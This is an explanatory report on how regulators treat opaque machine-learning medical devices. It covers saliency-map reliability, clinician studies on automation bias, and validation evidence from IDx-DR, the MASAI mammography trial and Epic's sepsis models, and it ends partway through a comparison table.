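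RegDesk's *Health Canada Pre-market Guidance for ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes the final guidance as non-binding and not meant to impose new obligations. A missing explanation alone should therefore not block a licence, but it could contribute to a refusal if it left the maker unable to show that the device is safe and effective. For example, if a company argues that doctors will catch its software's mistakes but gives them nothing to check the output against, Health Canada could reasonably reject that argument. The company would then need other evidence, such as a study of doctors using the software.

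### How the jurisdictions compare

China has review guidance for AI software, and South Korea issued guidance on generative AI devices in 2025. Neither country's regulator signed the 2024 joint principles, so we can't infer what they ask of opaque models from the British and Canadian positions. The table omits China, South Korea, Japan and Singapore, but their regulators may still have requirements.

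| Regulator | Binding? | Which questions must the maker answer? | What the regulator accepts instead of reasons for an output |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK (MHRA) | Device law is binding but silent on explainability; the Airlock recommendations are not binding | How well does it work? The recommendations add why it gave this output, depending on the user and the risk | Evidence of safety and performance; under the technical standard, a justification and other risk controls |
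| Canada (Health Canada) | The 2025 guidance is not binding | How well does it work? The joint principles add how it was built and, when available, its logic | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, and information for caregivers |
| US (FDA), reviewed devices | Special controls are; guidance is not | How was it built, and how well does it work? | Testing, labelling and monitoring |
| EU | MDR now; AI Act duties from August 2028 | How was it built, and how well does it work? | Clinical evidence, instructions and human oversight |

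## Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

The AI Airlock trials did not test whether explanations help clinicians notice a wrong recommendation, and Criterion 4 in the United States is largely based on the assumption that they do. An explanation protects patients only if it reflects what the model did, the clinician spots the mistake, and the clinician then overrides the software. Researchers have tested each of these steps. Explanations often make people more likely to follow good advice, but there is little evidence that they help people reject bad advice.

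### How heat maps and importance scores work

Many medical heat maps come from a method called Grad-CAM. An image network passes small filters over a scan, layer after layer, and its last filtering layer produces a stack of coarse grids. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the scan. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* describes how Grad-CAM turns these grids into a picture over a chest X-ray. In more detail, the software:

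1. takes the output to explain, such as the score for pneumonia;
2. calculates how much that score would rise if the values in each grid rose slightly, and uses the average as the grid's weight;
3. multiplies each grid's value by its weight at every square, adds up the results and sets negative totals to zero;
4. enlarges the result to the size of the X-ray and lays it over the image in colour.

Suppose a network has only two grids, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. In a square where their values are 4 and 1, the heat is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. The map shows only this total, so a bright patch over the lower lung could reflect fluid, the edge of the heart or a wire lying on the patient's chest. The map is also blurry, because a typical network reduces an image 224 pixels wide to a seven-by-seven grid.

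SHAP and LIME, the methods OncoFlow used, work by running a model repeatedly on altered inputs, as *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* notes. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for a patient without any of her data, 16% given only her age, 12% given only her blood pressure and 22% given both. Age adds 6 percentage points if it is included before blood pressure and 10 if it is included after, so SHAP assigns age the average, 8 points. Blood pressure gets 4 by the same method. The two values add up to the 12-point difference between the starting figure and her final prediction.

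A doctor can't tell from these credits, or from the lists of key variables under Criterion 4, whether the model gives age too much weight. The 4 points for blood pressure also don't mean that treating it would lower the patient's risk by that amount.

### Maps that ignore the model

A heat map can look sensible even if it has almost nothing to do with what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps at each stage. This erased what the network had learned, so a map that reflected that learning should have changed a great deal. The maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, stayed the same however many layers they randomized.

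Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels but did no better than chance on new images. Maps produced by Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. They compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and needs no training. On a chest X-ray, such a map might pick out the ribs and lungs and convince a doctor that the network had used them.

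Plain Grad-CAM passed both tests, as did simple gradient maps, which show how much each pixel affects the score. Integrated Gradients, another common method, had mixed results. Its numbers changed when the researchers scrambled the network, but a person could still make out the bird in the picture. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the scrambling test to its own image model, and the maps changed as they should. However, passing shows only that a map depends on the model. The map can still be hard to interpret or highlight the wrong place.

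*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared where seven saliency methods and radiologists located ten common findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding as a reference, and a separate group outlined it again to show how closely experts agree. A journal published the final version in October 2022, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*.

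Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference was on average 26.6% worse than that of the second group of radiologists, and 76.2% worse for lung lesions. Its overlap was better than the radiologists' on two findings, atelectasis and consolidation. The network was excellent at detecting support devices, with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point on the map fell on the device only 36% of the time.

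These comparisons covered only X-rays on which the network had correctly detected the finding. The radiologists also had the advantage of knowing which findings were present. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that when the model and the map disagree with an expert, it is hard to tell which of the two is at fault. Similarly, a doctor who sees a highlighted shoulder can't easily tell whether the network relied on the shoulder or found the pneumonia and the map is misleading.

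### Biased advice with an obvious warning

Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues tested what clinicians do when the map contains a clear warning. Their randomised online study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

Each clinician reviewed nine patients with acute respiratory failure, using their symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinician judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were each present. The Hospitalist reports that two cases came without AI, six with AI predictions and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.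 Miliard writes in *JAMA research* that three of the six AI cases used a reasonably accurate model and three used a deliberately biased one.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Pneumonia is a lung infection, so the researchers expected clinicians to see that something was wrong.

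Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73% of their judgements. The table shows the change in accuracy from that baseline, in percentage points.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Biased advice caused about eleven extra mistakes per hundred judgements, and the heat maps prevented about two of them. That small benefit was not statistically significant, according to Healthcare Dive. Most of the lost accuracy was in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did not have.

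The study is limited because its clinicians were younger than average and answered an online survey instead of treating patients. Nearly 67% did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, so training might have helped, although *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a more recent study in which AI-literacy training did not eliminate automation bias in diagnosis with a language model.

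The heat maps in Jabbour's study were nearly useless against biased advice, but critics sometimes wrongly cite the result as evidence that explanations do harm. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), for example, cites the 9.1-point loss in a passage on the counterproductive effects of transparency but leaves out the larger loss among clinicians who saw no explanation.

### Why average accuracy can mislead

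Studies of whether explanations improve accuracy have had mixed results. A 2026 scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies that measured performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed more accurately with explanations than with predictions alone. Heat maps helped less in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, where 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding the maps raised it to 88.5%, but that second increase could be due to chance.

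Explanations can raise average accuracy without helping people catch errors. If the software is usually right, anything that persuades people to follow it will tend to raise their accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, which was not a significant change. If the software were right in 80 cases out of 100, explanations at those rates would add almost four correct decisions where it was right and lose about half of one where it was wrong.

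Explanations can make people more likely to agree with an AI without making them more accurate. In a study of glaucoma referrals, *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), participants agreed with the AI 72% of the time when it gave no explanation and 78% or 79% when it did, but their accuracy did not differ significantly.

### When the advice is wrong

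Jabbour's team suggested that text might work better than heat maps. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists and 20 real cases. Some radiologists worked without AI. The others received one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

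Step-by-step reasoning produced the best results. Radiologists who received it were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received only the diagnosis. This is some of the best recent evidence for explanations. But part of the advantage could come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. It was not significant in cases where all three versions were right or all were wrong, although that comparison leaves out the cases where AI support mattered most.

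Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when they came with wrong reasoning (30.4%) as when comparable ones came without reasoning (30.6%). This doesn't support the researchers' view that the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the advice was correct. Radiologists also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning contained errors (94.0%) than when it was sound (90.8%). They would probably have done the opposite if they had been checking the reasoning closely.

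Radiologists did worst with the ranked list, choosing its first diagnosis 80% of the time when both that diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. This suggests that a list may not keep a clinician's judgement independent, although the FDA prefers software that offers several options. With 20 cases, though, the 80% figure depends on only a few wrong diagnoses.

Citations are another common safeguard, and they helped the cancer tool in the FDA's guidance qualify for the exemption. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examined how 46 physicians responded to citations. The table compares its results with those of the two experiments on written explanations. Each cell gives the figure without the explanation or citation first, then the figure with it.

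| Study | What the advice came with | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Written explanation | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Step-by-step reasoning, right or wrong to match the diagnosis | 90.1% → 90.8% | 69.4% → 69.6% |
| *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* | Supporting citation | 34% → 77% | 92% → 35% |

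The citation figures cover only physicians who answered incorrectly before seeing correct advice, or correctly before seeing incorrect advice. Overall, the AI raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study compared answers that had citations with answers that did not, so other differences between the answers may explain part of the effect. Still, a fall from 92% to 35% is alarming. A doctor can check a citation by reading the source, but the mere presence of one seems to have reassured many of these physicians.

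Expertise may offer some protection against wrong AI advice. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advice on skin conditions with 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors. The lay people had to tell melanoma from harmless moles. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 14.6 points if they saw only its prediction and by 21.1 points if a language model also explained it. The doctors had the harder task of naming the disease, and wrong advice barely affected their accuracy. The study appeared in Nature Medicine in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

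Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors were resilient. But without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. Among doctors who received written explanations, those who saw the AI's answer before giving their own were 19 percentage points more likely to be right only when the AI was right. The researchers recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer.

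### The dispute over opaque medicine

If explanations don't reliably help clinicians catch errors, regulators could stop asking for them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the Carnegie Mellon philosopher Alex John London argued that regulators should instead demand proof that a model is accurate for a specific use, and that insisting on explanations could mean settling for less accurate models. Doctors similarly rely on evidence that a drug helps patients, even when they don't know how it works. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of why it works.

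Convincing theories about mechanism can also be wrong. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which can precede sudden death. A large trial found that the drugs increased deaths.

London's comparison with lithium justifies accepting opaque models only if makers test them about as thoroughly in trials. The public record rarely shows that they do, and Abulibdeh's team in Toronto found hardly any studies of patient outcomes for AI devices. A lithium tablet is also the same in every hospital, while an imaging model's input changes with the scanner and its settings.

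Two papers from 2021 add that explanations can give false reassurance. In one of them, *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in health care*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam point out that the doctor has to guess what the model found in the highlighted area, and will tend to assume it found what she would have. They recommend thorough validation instead.

*Beware explanations from AI in health care*, by Boris Babic, Sara Gerke and colleagues, argues that post-hoc explanations give users only a false sense of understanding. These explanations often come from a second, simpler algorithm that imitates the opaque model's outputs, and the reasons it supplies may never have been used by the opaque model. The paper says regulators should concentrate on how safely and effectively a device performs in the hands of its intended users.

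The trials support much of the concern that explanations falsely reassure people, but not all of it. In Jabbour's trial, heat maps did not make clinicians trust biased advice more. The evidence for false reassurance is stronger for fluent text and citations than for heat maps, and stronger for lay people than for doctors. Regulators may be at greater risk than individual doctors, because Criterion 4 lets an explanation replace a review of accuracy.

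### The case for simpler models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, agrees that post-hoc explanations are unreliable but thinks regulators should not accept opaque models so easily. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she argues that a simplified explanation must be wrong for some patients, because one that always matched the model could replace it. She wants developers to build inherently interpretable models instead, which she says are often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful variables such as age and laboratory results.

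A model people can read makes some errors easy to find. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and had learned that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated asthma patients so intensively that more of them survived. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. Experts could see the asthma rule and remove it, whereas they might have missed it in a deep network.

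Rudin's argument is harder to apply to images, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. Even a readable model may not help its user catch individual mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked lay people to predict apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing its large errors than those who couldn't, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Unlike Caruana's experts, these participants were not looking for faults in the model.

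### What developers can find

Explanations have a better record with people who are looking for faults. Early in the pandemic, researchers published many models that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays very accurately. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee found that the accuracy of such models fell sharply on X-rays from other hospitals. The training images of infected and uninfected patients had come from different sources, so a model could score well by recognising the source. Heat maps helped show this, because they highlighted text markers and the edges of images as well as the lungs.

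The clinicians in Jabbour's study saw similar warnings and mostly missed them. They were diagnosing one patient at a time, with one map for each. A developer can look through hundreds of maps for a pattern, then cover the text marker and see if the score changes. She can also stop the release or retrain the model, while a doctor who distrusts a map can only ignore the software for that patient.

Heat maps can help developers find faults even when a model's results are correct. In *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 study of a chest X-ray model, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps from images that the model had classified correctly. In nine of them, they saw signs that the model was responding to image artefacts, which an accuracy score would not have shown.

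This suggests that regulators should ask makers to use explanations to search for shortcuts before sale, and to report what they found and how they confirmed it. Such a report would be more useful to an FDA reviewer or a notified body than a promise that doctors will see a heat map. The search would still miss some faults. For example, a model can learn to recognise a collapsed lung from the drain that doctors insert to treat it, and because the drain lies over the lung, the heat map would look reasonable. To find that shortcut, the maker would have to measure the model's accuracy separately in patients who have not yet had a drain.

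## Performance evidence in place of explanation

London's advice to regulators was to demand proof that a model is accurate for a specific use. The FDA had done this a year before his paper appeared, with a system that examines photographs of the eye. A regulator can check a model it doesn't understand, provided that someone can establish the right answer for each patient. The full procedure has four steps:

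1. The maker fixes the intended use, including the disease, the patients, the user and the equipment.
2. It freezes the model and sets the accuracy the model must reach, before anyone sees the results.
3. It runs the model on patients who played no part in its development, and compares each output with a reference diagnosis from experts who have not seen that output.
4. If clinicians will act on the output, it compares their performance with and without the tool.

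Skipping a step makes it easier to get a flattering result. A maker that sets its performance target after testing can choose one the model has already met. A model tested on the patients it was trained on may score well because it has memorized their data, and experts who know the model's output may be inclined to agree with it.

### Standalone tests, reader studies and outcome trials

A standalone test measures the algorithm's accuracy by itself. Makers can often run one on stored images, and it suits software that works without a clinician. If the software only advises, the test leaves out the person who makes the decision, and that person may ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

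In a reader study, clinicians assess cases with and without the software. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes one in which a mammography program raised radiologists' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%, while reading time stayed about the same. Used alone, the program outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists.

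Reader studies can make software look better than it would in a clinic. Researchers usually include far more cancers than a radiologist would see in ordinary screening, and the readers know that no patient depends on their answers. In the reader studies that *ESR Essentials* cites, AI had a pooled AUC of 0.87 on standard mammograms, compared with 0.81 for radiologists. When researchers compared AI with the original readings from real screening programmes, the two performed about equally well.

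An outcome trial follows patients whose care involved the software and patients whose care did not, and counts events such as missed cancers, strokes or deaths. This is the most direct way to find out whether the software helps patients, but it takes years and may need tens of thousands of people.

### The 2018 trial of IDx-DR

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Doctors can treat it if they find it early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye exams as often as recommended. IDx, a company in Iowa, built IDx-DR so family doctors' practices could screen for it. The system is autonomous, meaning no human expert has to read the retinal photographs.

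*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the system's authorisation. Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices across the United States enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no history of retinopathy. Their median age was 59, about 29% were African American and 16% were Hispanic. Practice staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training and then took two pictures of each eye. The software reported whether it had detected more than mild retinopathy, or that the pictures were too poor to use.

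A certified photographer then examined the same people with better equipment, which covered more than twice as much of the retina and measured its thickness. Three experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded those photographs by majority vote, without knowing the software's results. IDx funded the trial, but an outside company held the locked software so that IDx could not alter it or see the results early.

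The analysis covered 819 people. The IDx-DR software flagged 173 of the 198 with the disease (87.4% sensitivity) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (89.5% specificity). A planned statistical adjustment changed these figures to 87.2% and 90.7%, both above the targets of 85% and 82.5%.

However, the statistical tests were easier to pass than the targets suggest, because they were designed to rule out only a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The plausible range for sensitivity was 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be under 85%. The targets reflected both what the regulator required and how many patients IDx expected to enrol.

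Of the other 81 people, eight did not complete the procedures, 40 had no usable grade from the reading centre, and 33 had photographs that the software rejected. Ten of those 33 had the disease. Under the labelling, doctors should retest or refer anyone without a result, which should protect these patients if doctors do so. Abràmoff and colleagues also calculated a worst case in which the software was wrong about all 40 ungraded people. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, still high enough to pass the statistical test.

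An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, so a regulator relying on that figure would have expected it to miss 3% of cases. In the clinic, it missed about 13%. The researchers attribute the difference partly to novice photographers and partly to a stricter reference diagnosis, which could detect swelling that is hard to see in ordinary photographs.

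The FDA authorised IDx-DR on 11 April 2018, three months after receiving the application. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. According to the decision summary reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), the FDA accepted some missed cases because diabetic retinopathy progresses slowly and later screenings offer another chance to find it. A false alarm sends the patient to an eye specialist, whom people with diabetes should see every year anyway. The same error rates might be unacceptable in software for a disease that kills within days.

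IDx-DR is also easier to understand than a model like Allix5. It has separate detectors for signs that eye doctors already look for, such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and another algorithm that combines their results. The FDA commented favorably on this design. But the software tells the doctor only whether it detected the disease, and the evidence for its accuracy came from the 819 patients.

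### What later retinal devices had to prove

The FDA's decision created a device type whose special controls require makers of later devices to submit clinical performance data. AEYE Health tested its retinal software, AEYE-DS, on 531 people and won 510(k) clearance in November 2022. According to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* (2022), the software had to exceed 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity, and it reached 93% and 91%. These targets differ from IDx-DR's because the special controls require makers to measure accuracy but set no minimum.

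IDx, later renamed Digital Diagnostics, needed much less evidence for its updates. For a modified version cleared in 2021, the company stated that the changes did not affect clinical performance and referred the FDA to the 2018 trial, according to Innolitics. For version 2.3, cleared in 2022, it ran the new software on data from that trial (Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, 2022). In Innolitics' comparison of the two versions, sensitivity rose from 87.4% to 87.7% and specificity from 89.5% to 90.1%, while the share of people who received a result fell from 96.4% to 95.2%.

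Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison fair, but those patients' records no longer count as unseen data unless the company has kept them from its developers.

Makers of other devices may need even less evidence. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* notes that 510(k) clearance does not require prospective testing in people, so many AI devices reach the market with little or no clinical evaluation. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that a new device can inherit gaps in the evidence for its predicate. The special controls for a device type can prevent this, as they did when they required AEYE Health to run its own trial.

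The maker of IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it. The company also accepts legal liability by contract, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. In a Dutch study cited in *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, the device's sensitivity ranged from 79% to 91% and its specificity from 85% to 94%, depending on the standard used to grade the disease.

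### Why half the alarms can be wrong

A doctor who gets an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be right. She can't work this out from sensitivity and specificity alone, because it also depends on how common the disease is among the people tested.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 are ill, using a test with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%, close to IDx-DR's adjusted results. The test correctly flags 87 of the ill people and wrongly flags 9% of the 900 healthy people, or 81. Only about half of the 168 people flagged are ill.

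If only ten of the 1,000 people are ill, about one alarm in eleven is correct, even though the software and its error rates are the same.

| Ill people per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Ill people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 209 | 68 | 75% | 31 |
| 100 | 87 | 81 | 52% | 13 |
| 10 | 9 | 89 | 9% | 1 |

The top row resembles the IDx-DR trial, in which 24% of the people analysed had the disease and 73% of alarms were correct. Partway through the trial, the researchers began seeking out people with high blood sugar to find enough cases. Of the 500 people who joined without this targeting, 97 (19%) had the disease. At the trial's adjusted accuracy, a clinic whose patients resemble those 500 should expect about 69% of alarms to be correct.

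Sensitivity can also vary between populations, because advanced disease is often easier to detect. IDx-DR flagged 37 of the 38 people whose retinopathy or swelling threatened their sight, but only 136 of the other 160 people with the disease (85%). A hospital clinic with many advanced cases would probably measure a higher sensitivity than a family practice with the same software.

A performance claim holds only for a population like the one in the test. IDx-DR is intended for adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy, photographed with one model of camera. If IDx offered the software to everyone who visits a doctor, the existing trial could not show how many of the positive results would be correct.

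### The Swedish mammography trial

The IDx-DR trial measured accuracy but did not follow patients to see whether the software saved anyone's sight. The strongest recent evidence on outcomes comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden, which published its final results in January 2026.

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI program, Transpara, scored each exam from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the exams scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped them detect suspicious areas. The trial therefore tested radiologists and software together, which is what the MHRA had wanted its Project Glass Box guidance to emphasise.

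The main outcome was interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports these alongside the accuracy results. The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

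| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but this could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support as no worse than standard reading if they could rule out a 20% increase, which they narrowly did. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones, but Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive only.

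The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it doesn't mean that AI support prevented many interval cancers. In this trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of all cancers, including interval cancers. Even with the other group's rate of interval cancers, the AI group would have had a sensitivity of about 78%, so roughly two thirds of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening.

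Finding more cancers helps women only if those cancers would otherwise have harmed them, and some breast cancers grow so slowly that they never would. The expert panel argues that the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive tumors that had not reached the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, but a clear drop in interval cancers would have been more convincing.

The case for using AI to save radiologists' time is stronger. AI support cut the reading workload by 44% without a significant rise in false alarms. A health service short of radiologists could reasonably adopt it for that reason, even if patients do no better.

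MASAI doesn't show whether AI support reduces deaths from breast cancer, or how other products would perform. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review from September 2026, notes that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, has demonstrated an increase in detection. The software has also changed since MASAI, which used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers.

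No regulator's rule explains why this trial exists. The Swedish Cancer Society, the country's regional cancer centres and the government paid for it.

### What audits of the evidence found

Most cleared devices have no public evidence comparable to MASAI. An early audit by Eric Wu and colleagues (2021), *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, examined the FDA's summaries for 130 AI devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 devices, the summaries reported only retrospective studies, which use data collected before the study began. They reported no prospective study for any of the 54 devices the researchers considered high-risk, and no test at more than one site for 93 of the 130.

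Later audits cover more devices but find a similar problem. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices, of which 368 (53%) had summaries that reported at least one component of a study. Six of those studies were randomised trials. Only 323 summaries gave a sample size (median 300), and 31 gave the patients' demographics.

A sample of 300 patients may be too small to show that a device met its target. If 10% of the patients are ill, the sensitivity figure is based on only 30 people. If the device caught 26 of them, its measured sensitivity would be 87%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 70% to 95%.

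Buyers often can't find out whether a product works equally well for different patient groups. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (June 2026) reviewed 545 published validation studies of radiology products. Only 83 reported performance separately by age, sex, race or ethnicity, and six of those left out the number of patients in each group.

The Toronto-led count of 1,357 devices linked 34 of them to registered trials. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate for patients' health. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and only three trials involved radiology devices, although radiology accounts for 1,059 of the 1,357 devices.

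Makers may have given the FDA more evidence than these audits could find. The Toronto-led count, which relied on links in the FDA's summaries, could also miss a study like MASAI if someone registered it after the device's clearance. Still, asking doctors to trust test results in place of an explanation is hard to defend if they cannot see the results.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a leading American vendor of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and could alert staff when the score passed a threshold. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

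Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a widely used proprietary model for predicting sepsis on 38,455 hospital stays at their own medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of those cases (67%) at an alert threshold of 6. It generated alerts for 6,971 stays (18%), of which only about one in eight involved sepsis. The model also added little to what doctors already knew, since it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

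Part of the gap comes from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes and was too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Choosing a reference diagnosis is harder for sepsis than for an eye disease that experts can grade from photographs.

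Other hospitals had similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the model and found a pooled AUC of 0.65. The AUC at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

The Epic model had not been through FDA review. The FDA authorised its first AI tool for sepsis in 2024, according to *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* (2024). The paper that counted 1,357 devices nevertheless cites the Epic model to illustrate the danger of thin evidence for cleared devices. It better illustrates what can happen when hospitals install a model that neither a regulator nor an independent team has tested.

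Epic's sepsis model also complicates the case for simple models. Its first version was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as a paper risk score does. People could have read it fairly easily if Epic had published the weights, so it was opaque largely because of commercial secrecy. One input was whether doctors had ordered antibiotics, which they usually do because they already suspect an infection. An outside expert with a list of the inputs might have questioned that one before any hospital used the model. But someone had to test the model on patients to learn that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases.

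Epic released a second version in 2022, built from many decision trees and harder to interpret. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The new version outperformed the original at every site. The researchers excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at each site because Epic recommends ignoring early scores for patients without a blood count.

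Even this version needs local testing. The alert threshold had to be 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta to catch 60% of sepsis cases. A hospital that copied Emory's setting could miss many more cases than it expected. At those thresholds, 13% to 26% of alerts were right, depending on the site. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organisations still had the old one.

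### A sepsis tool that the FDA reviewed

The tool the FDA authorised in April 2024 was Sepsis ImmunoScore, from the American company Prenosis. Its intended use is much narrower than that of Epic's models. It covers adults in an emergency department or hospital whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. The software runs only when a doctor orders a score, as she would a laboratory test, and it uses up to 22 measurements to place the patient in one of four risk categories.

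Prenosis trained the model on 2,366 patients and tested it on 746 patients from three other sites, according to the decision summary in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* (2024). Three physicians reviewed the medical records to determine which patients had sepsis. The AUC had to exceed 0.75, and it was 0.81, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 0.86.

| | Epic's first model | Epic's second model | Sepsis ImmunoScore |
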